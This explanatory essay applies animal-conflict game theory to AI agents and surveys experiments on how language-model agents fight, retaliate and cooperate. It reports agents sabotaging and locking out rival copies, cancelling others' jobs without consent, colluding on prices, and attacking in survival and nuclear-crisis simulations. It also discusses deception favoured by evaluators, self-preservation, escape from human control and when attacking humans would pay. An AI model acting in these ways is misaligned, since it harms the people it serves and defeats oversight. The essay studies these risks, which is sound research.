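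In a comment on that post, Steve Phelps, co-author of a review of game theory and evolution, brought up the hawk-dove game. He thought that people who expect the cleverer side to win have in mind chess or Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. He wrote that most real encounters are repeated and that both sides can gain or lose together.

### The argument at its strongest

Suppose that thousands of AI agents compete for computing time, money and access to other systems, and one of them tries to take these by force, perhaps by sabotaging a rival's software or seizing its accounts. The attacker would meet many opponents, most of them more than once, and some would hit back. In the three-strategy game with V = 10 and C = 50, attacking does worse than not attacking once more than one opponent in six retaliates. Even an agent that pursues only power has as much reason as any other to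 avoid a losing fight.

The argument requires retaliators, but the hawk-dove game that Phelps cited has none. A fifth of the game's stable population are hawks, so people worried about AI agents seizing power would find little reassurance in it.

Phelps also argued that a less intelligent side can win. The hawk-dove game is sometimes called Chicken, after contests like the one in Schelling's example, where a driver throws out his steering wheel so that a rational opponent will swerve. Phelps noted that people made similar arguments during the Cold War for taking humans out of the decision to retaliate and putting weapons on automatic alert. Schelling's driver wins by giving up an option, whereas a power-seeking agent tries to keep as many options as possible.

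*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game in which two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human playing against a machine that is very good at prediction writes 9, expecting the machine to predict this and write 1. The machine does so, and gets only one dollar because it predicted the human's choice.

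In both examples the advantage goes to whichever side commits, whether or not its aims are peaceful. A driver who can't swerve and a player who demands nine dollars out of ten are both playing hawk. An AI system could use the same method against humans. If both sides demand nine dollars, both get nothing. Chicken also assumes that a crash is equally bad for both drivers, whereas a stronger side is less likely to lose a fight. With V = 10 and C = 50, an opponent that would win more than five fights in six does better to fight than to give way, even if the weaker side is fully committed to fighting.

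Kiel Brennan-Marquez makes a broader case in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, a contest essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose goals differ from those of its makers. He argues that powerful groups with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. Criminal gangs and large companies rarely use their resources to destroy rivals when they could look for new markets. Attacks also tend to take a heavier toll on the attacker as they continue, because the victims adapt and retaliate, and desperate groups can do far more damage than their size suggests. He doesn't think greater ability changes this, since it makes enemies easier to avoid as well as to destroy.

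One version of the essay gives probabilities that he labels as guesses. If power-seeking AGI appears, he gives a 25% chance that its goals conflict directly with humanity's and a 70% chance that they are unrelated. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% in the first case and 2–3% in the second, which comes to about 8% overall (he gives 9%). Retaliation matters only where goals conflict, so his optimism comes mainly from the chance that they are unrelated.

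Many of his examples aren't contests. Humans swim away from jellyfish because jellyfish have nothing humans want. Where humans have wanted the same land as weaker species, as in the rainforests he mentions, those species have often fared badly. A reader on the forum objected that nobody can calculate what such an AGI would do, but that objection applies equally to confident predictions of disaster.

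### Whether selection acts on AI agents as it does on animals

Retaliation removes hawks from an animal population by reducing the number of offspring they leave. It could remove aggressive AI agents in the same way only if an agent's success in contests determined how many copies of it existed or how many other agents imitated it.

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will act on AI and favour the wrong traits. He applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, their descendants resemble them, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and some succeed in the market while others disappear. Hendrycks expected competition between companies and between armies to produce agents that deceive, seek power and follow weak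 moral constraints, which would make them hawks in the terms of the animal conflict models.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich call a population *domesticated* if humans control its reproduction. Natural selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning that no one chooses the survivors for a purpose. But developers choose which AI systems to build, copy and release. They also redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas across product lines, which makes the process even less like biological evolution.

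A domesticated system needn't be safe, since some breeders want fighting dogs and an army may want lethal machines. But Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, doubts that even hostile governments would want weapons that pursue their own ends. He also argues that fierce competition between companies can make products safer, as it has in aviation, because customers avoid airlines that crash. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes a similar view, predicting that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive and prone to flattery. All these arguments rest on analogy rather than on measurements of what competition does to AI agents.

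The most serious objection is that an AI system that understood how developers select systems might hide its selfishness until they had released it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this reasoning starts with a system that is already selfish, when it needs to explain how the system became selfish. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, they argue, each of many generations of systems would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and selecting against it.

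In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) gives a reason to doubt that reply. In his model, AI systems design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each one gets. If misleading the human evaluators increases a system's share, selection favours deception along with real ability. Deception can begin with an accidental tendency to mislead, without any selfishness, if evaluators reward it. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. His result is a proof about a simplified model in which AI systems don't respond to one another, so it can't show whether retaliation would spread.

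An experiment has shown that selection can act quickly on AI agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of twenty agents that did arithmetic for pay. The agents all ran on the same large language model (LLM) and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. In a market that charged agents for each token (a small unit of text) they produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although it did not affect earnings. It fell because agents that wrote less also reasoned less and made more mistakes.

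The agents never learned the rules of their market, so none of them planned this. The result supports Hendrycks's view that competition can produce traits nobody chose, even when humans set up how the population reproduces. It provides no evidence about aggression, because the agents never interacted. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) simulated selection among agents that do interact and found a bias towards cooperation in ten of twelve combinations of model and instructions.

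Selection can also work through learning. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026) notes that when many agents learn by reinforcement, repeating what has brought them rewards, their collective behaviour approximates the replicator dynamics, with reward in place of reproductive success. Phelps made a similar point about social learning. The animal models may therefore apply to agents that train against one another, even if humans control all the copying.

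Boudry and Friederich's distinction weakens the hopeful argument as well as the fearful one. If humans decide which agents to copy, retaliation spreads only where humans reward it, and companies that sell agreeable assistants have little reason to reward it. The likely result is a population of doves that stays peaceful because of human selection. An agent that escaped human control and began copying itself would then be a hawk in a population that does not retaliate.

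Boudry and Friederich agree that such an escape would be dangerous, and compare it to an animal going feral. They accept Hendrycks's conclusion for AI systems that reproduce and compete without supervision. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry think the risk is closer. The abstract of their 2026 paper, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, lists agents that deploy themselves among the developments pushing AI towards open-ended evolution. According to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they want humans to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction. Boudry replied in the same journal that AI is still domesticated, so the dispute is largely about how long that will last.

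### Equal strength

Two copies of the same model on the same hardware are more evenly matched than any two stags. Boudry and Friederich point out that developers also borrow from one another, which tends to keep rival systems similar in ability. An attacker in such a population would win only about half its fights.

But the prize in a contest between AI agents may make the winner stronger in the next one. A stag that wins a fight gets mates but not bigger antlers, whereas an agent that wins computing power can run faster or make more copies of itself.

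Suppose that an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the two sides' combined computing power, and that the winner takes everything the loser had. With V = 10 and C = 50, an agent can profit by attacking a retaliator once it has more than eleven times its opponent's power. It reaches eleven times after ten victories in a row against opponents of the size it started with. The chance of winning all ten is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, or one in eleven.

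For a typical agent, then, attacking is a bad strategy. But if 1,000 agents tried it against separate opponents, about 90 would become strong enough that retaliation no longer deterred them. Selection among animals depends on average success, so a few lucky hawks make no difference. But if winning agents keep and use what they take, a few lucky ones may be enough to end the balance that deters attacks.

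Weaker agents could unite against such a winner, but each would do better to leave the fighting to the others. Copies of one agent might not have this problem. One comment on the chimpanzee post suggests that copies could share goals and update one another's memories, which would let them retaliate together. The same sharing would equally help an aggressor's copies attack together.

Others in that discussion disagreed about whether one side could pull far ahead. One said nobody knows where the next threshold of intelligence lies, beyond which all other differences stop mattering. Another thought there was no such threshold, because humans overtook chimpanzees by accumulating knowledge over generations, and AI could only do the same faster. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question.

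### Repeated encounters

In the running example, hitting back at an equal is worthwhile when the chance of meeting again is above 0.8, and some AI agents should easily exceed that. Two agents that buy and sell for different companies might deal with each other thousands of times. Their logs could keep a record of an attack indefinitely, whereas a female cleaner fish showed no sign of remembering a chase an hour later.

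Logs can help even when two agents meet only once. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025), simulated players inferred one another's preferences and strategies from what they observed. Cooperation emerged in single encounters as long as others could watch. The eavesdroppers in Johnstone's model remember only who won a fight, but a log can also record who attacked first and whether the victim fought back.

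Software also makes it easy to escape a reputation, since an owner can rename an agent, wipe its memory or replace it with a fresh copy. Suppose two agents have a 95% chance of meeting again after each encounter, but each time there is some chance that the aggressor returns with no memory of the fight. The defender still gains by hitting back only if the chance of memory loss is below about 16%. Above that, it would have to retaliate too often against an aggressor that had forgotten the last fight.

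Retaliating against one copy of an agent can also deter the others. If ten copies of an aggressor learn from one fight, and the defender regularly deals with all ten, hitting back leaves the defender better off when the chance of meeting each of them again is above 0.29. But copies can share news of a victim's weakness just as quickly, so an agent that gives way once to one copy may soon face demands from all of them.

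The victim also has to know who attacked it. An animal can see what is biting it, but an agent whose files have disappeared may not know which rival deleted them, or whether anyone did. If it guesses wrong, it starts a fight with a peaceful neighbour and leaves the real attacker unpunished. Cant concluded that the penalty behind an animal's threat must reliably fall on the offender.

### What an agent can lose

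C may be small for an AI agent with a recent backup. The owner can restore the software, so the agent loses only what the backup doesn't contain, such as recent work, money, permissions or the trust of its partners. The table below shows the running example with C at 50 and with C at 5, assuming for the second that backups let both sides recover 90% of the loss.

| With V = 10 | C = 50 | C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
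| What an equal attacker loses by fighting a retaliator instead of sharing | 25 | 2.5 |
| Share of a peaceful population that must hit back to deter hawks | 17% | 67% |
| Chance of winning above which attacking a retaliator pays | 92% | 67% |
| Chance of disabling the target above which a first strike pays | 83% | 33% |
| Defender's average if it hits back at an equal | −20 | 2.5 |

Backups weaken deterrence in the first four rows, since an attacker needs less of an advantage and a peaceful population needs more retaliators. The last row favours the defender. With C at 5, hitting back is better than giving way even if the defender never meets the attacker again, so the threat is believable and retaliation is more likely.

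If only the attacker has backups, the defender is at a disadvantage. The defender still gains from hitting back only if the probability of meeting the attacker again is above 0.8, but the attacker gains from fighting on until the defender gives up whenever that probability is above one third.

An agent facing replacement may have nothing to lose, like a male fig wasp that will never leave his fig. If it has a goal that it can pursue only by continuing to run, even a small chance of success justifies a fight. Many AI researchers expect advanced systems to develop an interest in their own survival because an agent can't achieve anything once it is switched off.

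Boudry would rather have AI systems with no instinct for self-preservation. He compares them to the cow in Douglas Adams's novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, which wants the diners to eat it. Such a system would not fight its replacement, but threatening to shut it down would not change its behaviour, because it would be indifferent to being shut down. It might still do harm in the course of its work, and other agents could deter it only by threatening that work.

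Estimates of C for real AI agents are currently guesses. An animal's losses all reduce the same thing, its expected number of offspring, but an AI agent's losses depend on its goals, which its developers may not know exactly.

### Striking first

Being software gives an agent some advantages in striking first. It may already have access to a rival's systems because the two work together, and it can act within seconds. A commenter on the chimpanzee post illustrated a difference in speed by imagining being awake only one day a month while everyone else carried on as usual. The commenter expected to be overwhelmed after a few such days.

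A defender can protect itself by keeping copies in several places. Suppose that an attack on any one copy has a 95% chance of disabling it, and that each copy can retaliate on its own. If the attacks are independent, the attacker disables all of the copies 86% of the time when there are three and 81% of the time when there are four. With C at 50, a fourth copy is enough to make the strike unprofitable.

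The assumption that copies fail independently is hard to meet, though, because identical copies have identical flaws. If there is a 90% chance that one hidden weakness disables them all, a hundred copies protect the defender no better than one. Copies that differ in design or run on separate networks are safer. The defender must also keep its money and its access, because it can't punish anyone without them.

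Another forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, assumes that attackers will have the advantage. It describes a world with many AGIs that can improve themselves as a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the first to attack wins. The author doubts that the AGIs could hold back indefinitely unless they found a way of coordinating that no human has thought of, and hopes that people will see the danger in time and stop AGI from spreading.

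A commenter saw a contradiction between this and the post's claim that the first AGI would find it difficult to prevent others from being developed. If the first to attack wins, the first AGI could attack before it had any rivals. The two claims are compatible only if attacking gets easier with time, for example because weapons improve faster than defences. Retaliation can't deter an attack that leaves nobody able to retaliate, as the post says, but neither the author nor the commenter offers evidence that attacks between AI systems would do that.

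In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) tested LLMs in two-player games where any attack ended the game, so the other player could not retaliate. An attack occurred in 65% of these games.

### Commitment

Training might give an AI agent a fixed disposition to hit back, like the one a retaliator inherits. A model's internal settings usually stay fixed while it is in use, so opponents that had dealt with one copy could predict how other copies would respond to an attack. The disposition might then commit the agent to retaliating, much as throwing out the steering wheel commits a driver in a game of chicken to going straight.

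However, a company whose agent is about to enter a ruinous fight can still give it new instructions, retrain it or switch it off. Attackers who know this may doubt its threat to retaliate. Agents that reason before they act can also notice that a fight isn't worth having.

Letting agents read each other's code could solve part of this problem. In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one. A player can submit a program that shares with peaceful opponents and fights aggressive ones, and the opponent's program can verify the threat by reading the code.

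Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read such programs well enough. The models predicted from the code alone whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. This shows that commitment through code is feasible for simple programs, although even the best model misjudged about one in eight. When the researchers told agents to use deception, some of them wrote feints into their code.

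The method is harder to apply to a trained model, because its behaviour comes from a vast number of parameters that nobody can read as they would a short program. An opponent would also need proof that the agent was running the program it had published.

Another disadvantage of automatic retaliation is that it responds to false alarms. Suppose two retaliators with V = 10 and C = 50 mistake an accident for an attack in 4% of their contests, and fight to the end each time. Their average payoff falls from 5 to 4, which is no better than the average in a population of hawks and doves. Humans may therefore want to be able to cancel a counterattack, but an attacker who expects them to do so has less to fear.

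### When one side is human

For now, humans are like the dominant animals in Clutton-Brock and Parker's account of punishment. Humans own the computers, decide which systems to copy, and can switch off most agents at little risk to themselves. Because the risk is so low, the threat of punishment is credible even without a prior commitment to carry it out.

Retaliation does have to be accurately targeted. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models humans who restore AI systems after failures or give extra resources to those whose behaviour they like. Mutual benefit isn't enough to make helpful behaviour spread, because the systems that help must do better than those that don't. If humans target their support too inaccurately, selection doesn't favour any helpful behaviour, even when only humans can restore the systems.

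A small example, separate from that paper's model, shows why. Suppose that a system loses 4 points by helping humans, and that humans give 10 points to each system they judge to be helpful. If they judge correctly 80% of the time, a helpful system receives 8 points on average and an unhelpful one receives 2. The difference of 6 is more than the 4 points lost by helping, so helpful systems do better. If humans are right only 65% of the time, the difference is 3, which is less than 4, and unhelpful systems spread. Deceptive systems make human judgments less accurate, so the effect of deception that Harris found directly threatens human control.

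Humans may also find it harder to carry out their threats as they come to rely on AI. A company that has handed its accounts and customers to an agent would lose a great deal by switching it off. People also can't restore themselves from backups or work at the speed of software. If AI systems became strong enough to win 95% of fights, attacking humans would benefit them in the running example even if humans hit back every time.

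AI agents that deterred one another would not necessarily leave humans alone. Plain retaliators would be no danger to peaceful humans, but an agent that can tell its opponents apart could share with those able to hit back and rob the rest. If the contested resource is worth V = 10, a plain retaliator would average 5 against both other AI agents and defenceless humans. The discriminating agent would also average 5 against other AI agents but would average 10 against defenceless humans, and nothing in the model stops its strategy from spreading.

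AI agents could stop one another from attacking humans by punishing such attacks. Animals seldom punish on another's behalf unless they gain from it, so blind selection is unlikely to produce agents that punish on humans' behalf without gaining from it. People could deliberately breed such agents, as they have bred dogs to guard sheep, as long as people decide which agents to copy.

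## How AI agents behave in conflicts with one another

Researchers have begun to put AI agents into conflicts and record what they do. These experiments include many of the conditions that the animal models require, in different combinations, though most did not mainly test whether the threat of retaliation restrains an attacker.

### Three copies and one server

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the closest thing so far to an animal contest between AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had noticed a similar conflict in real use. To reproduce it, the researchers started three copies of one Claude model, each on its own virtual machine. They told each copy to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. No copy knew at first that the others existed. The program could end up in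 only one language, so only one copy could complete its task. Each model was tested in 120 runs of four hours each.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, took away one another's access to the shared machine, and disguised their own software so that rivals would leave it alone. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

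- **Force:** one copy locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one refused to go on.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on after four hours.

Runs with Mythos 5, the strongest model in the experiment, ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview usually settled within two hours.

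Before a truce, copies often left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs they instead held a tournament, comparing how well the program performed in each programming language. The copy working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but that Rust would probably win. Rust won, and the other two copies gave up their tasks.

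The 98% figure measures only how runs ended, and Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. Anthropic concluded that more capable models can take forceful action faster without being better at coordinating.

### Retaliation, bullying or assessment?

The fights began when one copy installed its own version of the program, overwriting another copy's, and the other copy mistook this for an attack. In the 1973 simulation, a retaliator can always tell a dangerous move from a harmless one, but on the shared server ordinary work did the same damage as sabotage, so even a copy that only retaliated could start a fight.

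In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one copy won by force, then undid the lockout and agreed to a truce. A hawk would have kept what it had won. A bully also attacks and later backs down, but only because its opponent fights back. These copies gave way after their rivals had lost the means to fight, so fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for the truce.

Assessment fits slightly better, although the copies were identical and so had little to learn about each other's strength. They instead had to find out what the others wanted. According to Anthropic, copies made truces when they recognised that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and were not hostile.

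In the animal models, no strategy gives back a prize it has already won, because an animal's payoff includes only its own reproductive success. The copies seem to have weighed other things. When one Mythos Preview copy considered a lockout, it worried about harming real colleagues, but also about an endless fight that would leave the system unusable.

The tournament settled the matter without a fight, as a roaring contest between stags can. It revealed which program ran better but, unlike roaring, not which contestant would win a fight, so a losing copy could have gone on fighting on equal terms. The result held because the losers accepted it, as intruders accept ownership under the bourgeois strategy.

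The experiment can't show whether the prospect of retaliation deterred any copy, because every copy could retaliate until it lost access. The copies also had little to protect, since a loser failed at its task but suffered no lasting harm, and they faced no later contests. Anthropic says more generally that agents have "no reputation to lose" and that people can copy them or give them new work at will.

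### When every opponent is a copy

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. Copies of a model in similar circumstances tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In another experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of work the same name.

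This similarity would change the hawk-dove game. With V = 10 and C = 50, the stable population plays hawk 20% of the time. Opponents choose independently, so two hawks meet in only 4% of contests. If two copies played hawk at the same rate but always made the same choice, both would play hawk in 20% of their contests. Dangerous fights would be five times as common, and the average payoff would fall from 4 to 0.

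Agents could also avoid fighting because they are similar. An agent that knows its opponent will make the same choice can expect −20 from attacking and 5 from displaying, so it should display. This reasoning doesn't depend on retaliation, but it fails when the opponent is a different model.

Agents may also avoid conflict with one another in ways that harm others. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers and gave them a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

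### Taking from a shared budget

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied milder conflicts with newer models. In one of its four settings, four to sixteen researchers each had an agent run jobs overnight on a shared computing budget that was too small for all of them. The agents could message one another. They could also cancel or shrink one another's jobs, so each had equal power to attack.

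Agents running on GPT and Qwen models did this without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, compared with an average of 0.59 for Claude Sonnet 5 and none for Claude Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models compared, also judged whether there had been consent. Runs with such attacks usually produced more value than runs of the same scenario without them. Cancelling an unimportant job can free money for an important one, whereas a fight between two hawks only destroys value.

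Few attacks are not evidence of successful deterrence, because agents that do nothing don't attack either. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. The peaceful Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% when a single agent acted for everyone. Results improved at every team size when Paliskara and colleagues added a leader to the Claude teams to direct the other agents.

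### Attacks that nobody can answer

Some experiments leave out retaliation, which makes them useful for comparison. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 written scenarios about high-stakes AI risks, each with a single decision. Of these, 379 had the structure of the hawk-dove game, also called chicken. Models chose the action that was best for both sides together 77% of the time in chicken, but only 47% in the prisoner's dilemma.

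The difference fits the animal models. Holding back makes sense in chicken if the opponent might attack, but in a single prisoner's dilemma attacking is better whatever the other side does. The AI models varied widely, though, from 92% in chicken for Claude 4.5 Opus to 36% for Qwen3 8B. The scoring also often can't distinguish one side giving way from both cooperating, because total welfare in chicken is often the same in both cases. In the running example, two doves get 10 points between them, and so do a hawk and the dove it chases off.

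In Chupilkin's game, any attack ended play. The outcomes were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the worst result was to hold back while the other side attacked. Of the 52 attacks in the basic version, 51 came in the first period. Adding a third player raised the share of games with an attack from 65% to 81%. When players knew the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in an attack, usually in the first period. Public messages lowered the share of games with an attack to 42.5%. In one of the games with messages, a GPT-5 player proposed that each side announce an attack one period ahead, which would remove the advantage of striking first.

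These averages combine models that behaved very differently under identical payoffs. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic version or the version with messages, whereas 96% of GPT-5's games across all versions ended in an attack.

Agents had even less reason to avoid attacking in the survival simulation described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). Two agents started side by side on a grid, each with 20 units of energy and no food in sight. Staying still used one unit per step, moving used two, and an agent with no energy died. An agent could share its energy or attack to kill the other and take its energy. The instructions described these actions but didn't mention survival as a goal.

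This resembles the situation of armed fig wasps, where fighters have almost no future to protect and the first blow usually decides the fight. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini 2.5 models in 50%. Two Claude models, GPT-4.1 and two smaller GPT models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model, so small differences mean little.

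GPT-4o also attacked less often when the instructions called the situation a game, in 17% of trials instead of 83%, even though the payoffs were the same. Payoffs therefore can't be the only influence on these agents, and results from games may be a poor guide to what agents do elsewhere.

### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated crises in which retaliation was always possible. Each game involved two nuclear powers with unequal forces, each led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides remembered earlier turns, though most of these memories faded.

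At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Threats rarely deterred opponents, and the few that did came from players that had already shown they would follow through. Opponents reduced their own aggression only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, including threats, and only 18% of the time after the actual use of nuclear weapons.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models. It usually announced restraint and then showed it, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Although it had more nuclear weapons than they did, it was still a dove because it didn't hit back.

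GPT-5.2 won six of eight games with a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in every one, sometimes on the last turn, after a long period of restraint. A player about to lose for good is in much the same position as an animal with little future. The games with deadlines also had different plots from those without, so differences in behavior between them may not be due to the deadline alone.

Some of the games' scenarios included warnings that a country would lose its allies or its government if it backed down. Such severe penalties for retreat may help explain why no AI player in any game chose any of the eight options for making a concession. In the 1973 simulation, too, attacking became the better choice when the penalty for retreating unhurt was high enough.

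The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from these accidents.

Believable threats did not guarantee peace. Claude's game against itself, in which both sides had a reputation for following through, reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, so neither shows what usually happens. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) also warned against applying the results to the real world, because the scenarios were extreme and Payne had not used the companies' best models.

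### Hitting back in repeated games

Retaliation is most likely to work when opponents meet many times, and many language models do retaliate in such encounters. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games and measured how often they cooperated after their opponent had cooperated or defected.

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection |
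|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The first two behave much like retaliators, and GPT-5 Nano behaves like a hawk.

Most of these games had ten rounds, and the players knew it. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round and never in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer respond. This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of retaliation restrains a model. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, so something else must account for much of its restraint. Affonso ran the strongest models only once against each opponent in each game, so the figures for any one of these models are imprecise.

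A company can also change how a model tends to behave without meaning to. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time, while its later GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. An agent that has learned how an opponent responds to attack may have to learn again after the opponent's model is updated.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested how the length of a relationship affects which strategies survive. In their experiment, 24 players played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, starting with two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies and those that scored badly lost them. Players got 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0.

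Suppose the opponent answers a single defection by defecting forever. A defector then gets 5 points once and 1 in every later round, whereas a cooperator gets 3 every time. If w is the chance of another round, cooperating is better when

3/(1 − w) > 5 + w/(1 − w), or **w > 1/2.**

In the tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85% of the time when w was 0.9, 77% when it was 0.75 and 2% when it was 0.25. In the tournament with w at 0.25, Gemini grew from two players to sixteen, while OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96% of the time and had died out by the third phase.

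At w = 0.75, the number of players of each of the twelve types stayed the same throughout. GPT-4o Mini was safe among players that mostly cooperated with cooperators, much as doves are safe among retaliators. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, but the change in Gemini's behaviour is too large to be due to chance in a few rounds.

Language models can also write a complete strategy in advance, which commits an agent to retaliating. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000-round prisoner's dilemmas, then turned them into programs. Most of the cooperative and neutral programs began by cooperating and then roughly copied the opponent's last move. With the basic instructions, GPT-4o's programs earned these averages per round:

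| Payoff to | against aggressive | against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

An aggressive program does badly in a cooperative population because its opponents retaliate, although it still outscores each opponent it fights, as the hawk did in the 1973 simulation. A cooperative program also does badly in an aggressive population. When only these two types are present, cooperative programs spread if they make up more than about 22% of the population. Below that share, aggressive programs spread. The initial mix therefore determines whether the population becomes peaceful or violent, as it did with retaliators and the mixture of hawks and bullies.

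The outcome depends on how the models write their programs. When GPT-4o criticised and revised its strategies first, the cooperative programs did better than the aggressive ones against both types, so aggressive programs could no longer dominate the population. Errors also affected the results. When Willis and colleagues reversed 10% of moves at random, the scores of Claude's cooperative programs with one another fell from 2.99 points per round to 2.07, presumably because accidental defections provoked retaliation.

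### Paying to punish

Few experiments with language models let agents punish one another for past actions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents could contribute to a common fund. Each round, they chose between a group whose members could spend their own tokens to reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) reports that conventional language models sustained contributions of 69–94%, while models trained to reason at length before answering sustained only 27–63%. The reasoning models' written reasoning included explicit arguments for leaving the contributions to others. Better reasoning may therefore weaken punishment on a group's behalf, since it makes the advantage of not contributing easier to see.

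Punishment also works only if its target learns from it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran ten-round public goods games with small Qwen 2.5 models. Human contributions normally decline during these games, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't defect in the final round when the instructions pointed it out. Teo concluded that they don't revise their beliefs about other players from round to round. Punishing such a model to change its behaviour would be a waste, though larger models that respond to an opponent's last move should be easier to influence.

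### What a direct test would need

The experiments differ in which conditions of the animal models they meet:

| Experiment | Equal strength | Memory of the opponent | Repeated encounters | What a loser loses | Can the target hit back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (shared server) | Yes | Within a run | Many clashes in one run | Its task | Until it loses access |
| Paliskara and colleagues (shared budget) | Yes | Within a run | Within a run | Its user's jobs | Yes |
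| Cobben and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Points in a story | No |
| Chupilkin | Yes | Little | Until the first attack | Rank of outcome | No |
| Masumori and Ikegami | Yes | Three steps | Briefly | Its simulated life | Rarely |
| Payne | No | Yes, but fading | Within a game | A fictional war | Yes |
| Affonso | Yes | Yes | Usually ten rounds | Points | Yes |
| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Yes | Within a match | Varied | Points and copies | Yes |
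| Willis and colleagues | Yes | Within a match | 1,000 rounds | Points and copies | Yes |

A direct test would compare two versions of the same conflict that differ only in whether the target can hit back, with the same prize, agents of the same strength and the same future prospects. The agents would need to be able to tell which version they were in. Researchers would count first attacks instead of recording how conflicts end. If agents attacked equally rarely in both versions, their training would explain their restraint better than fear of retaliation would.

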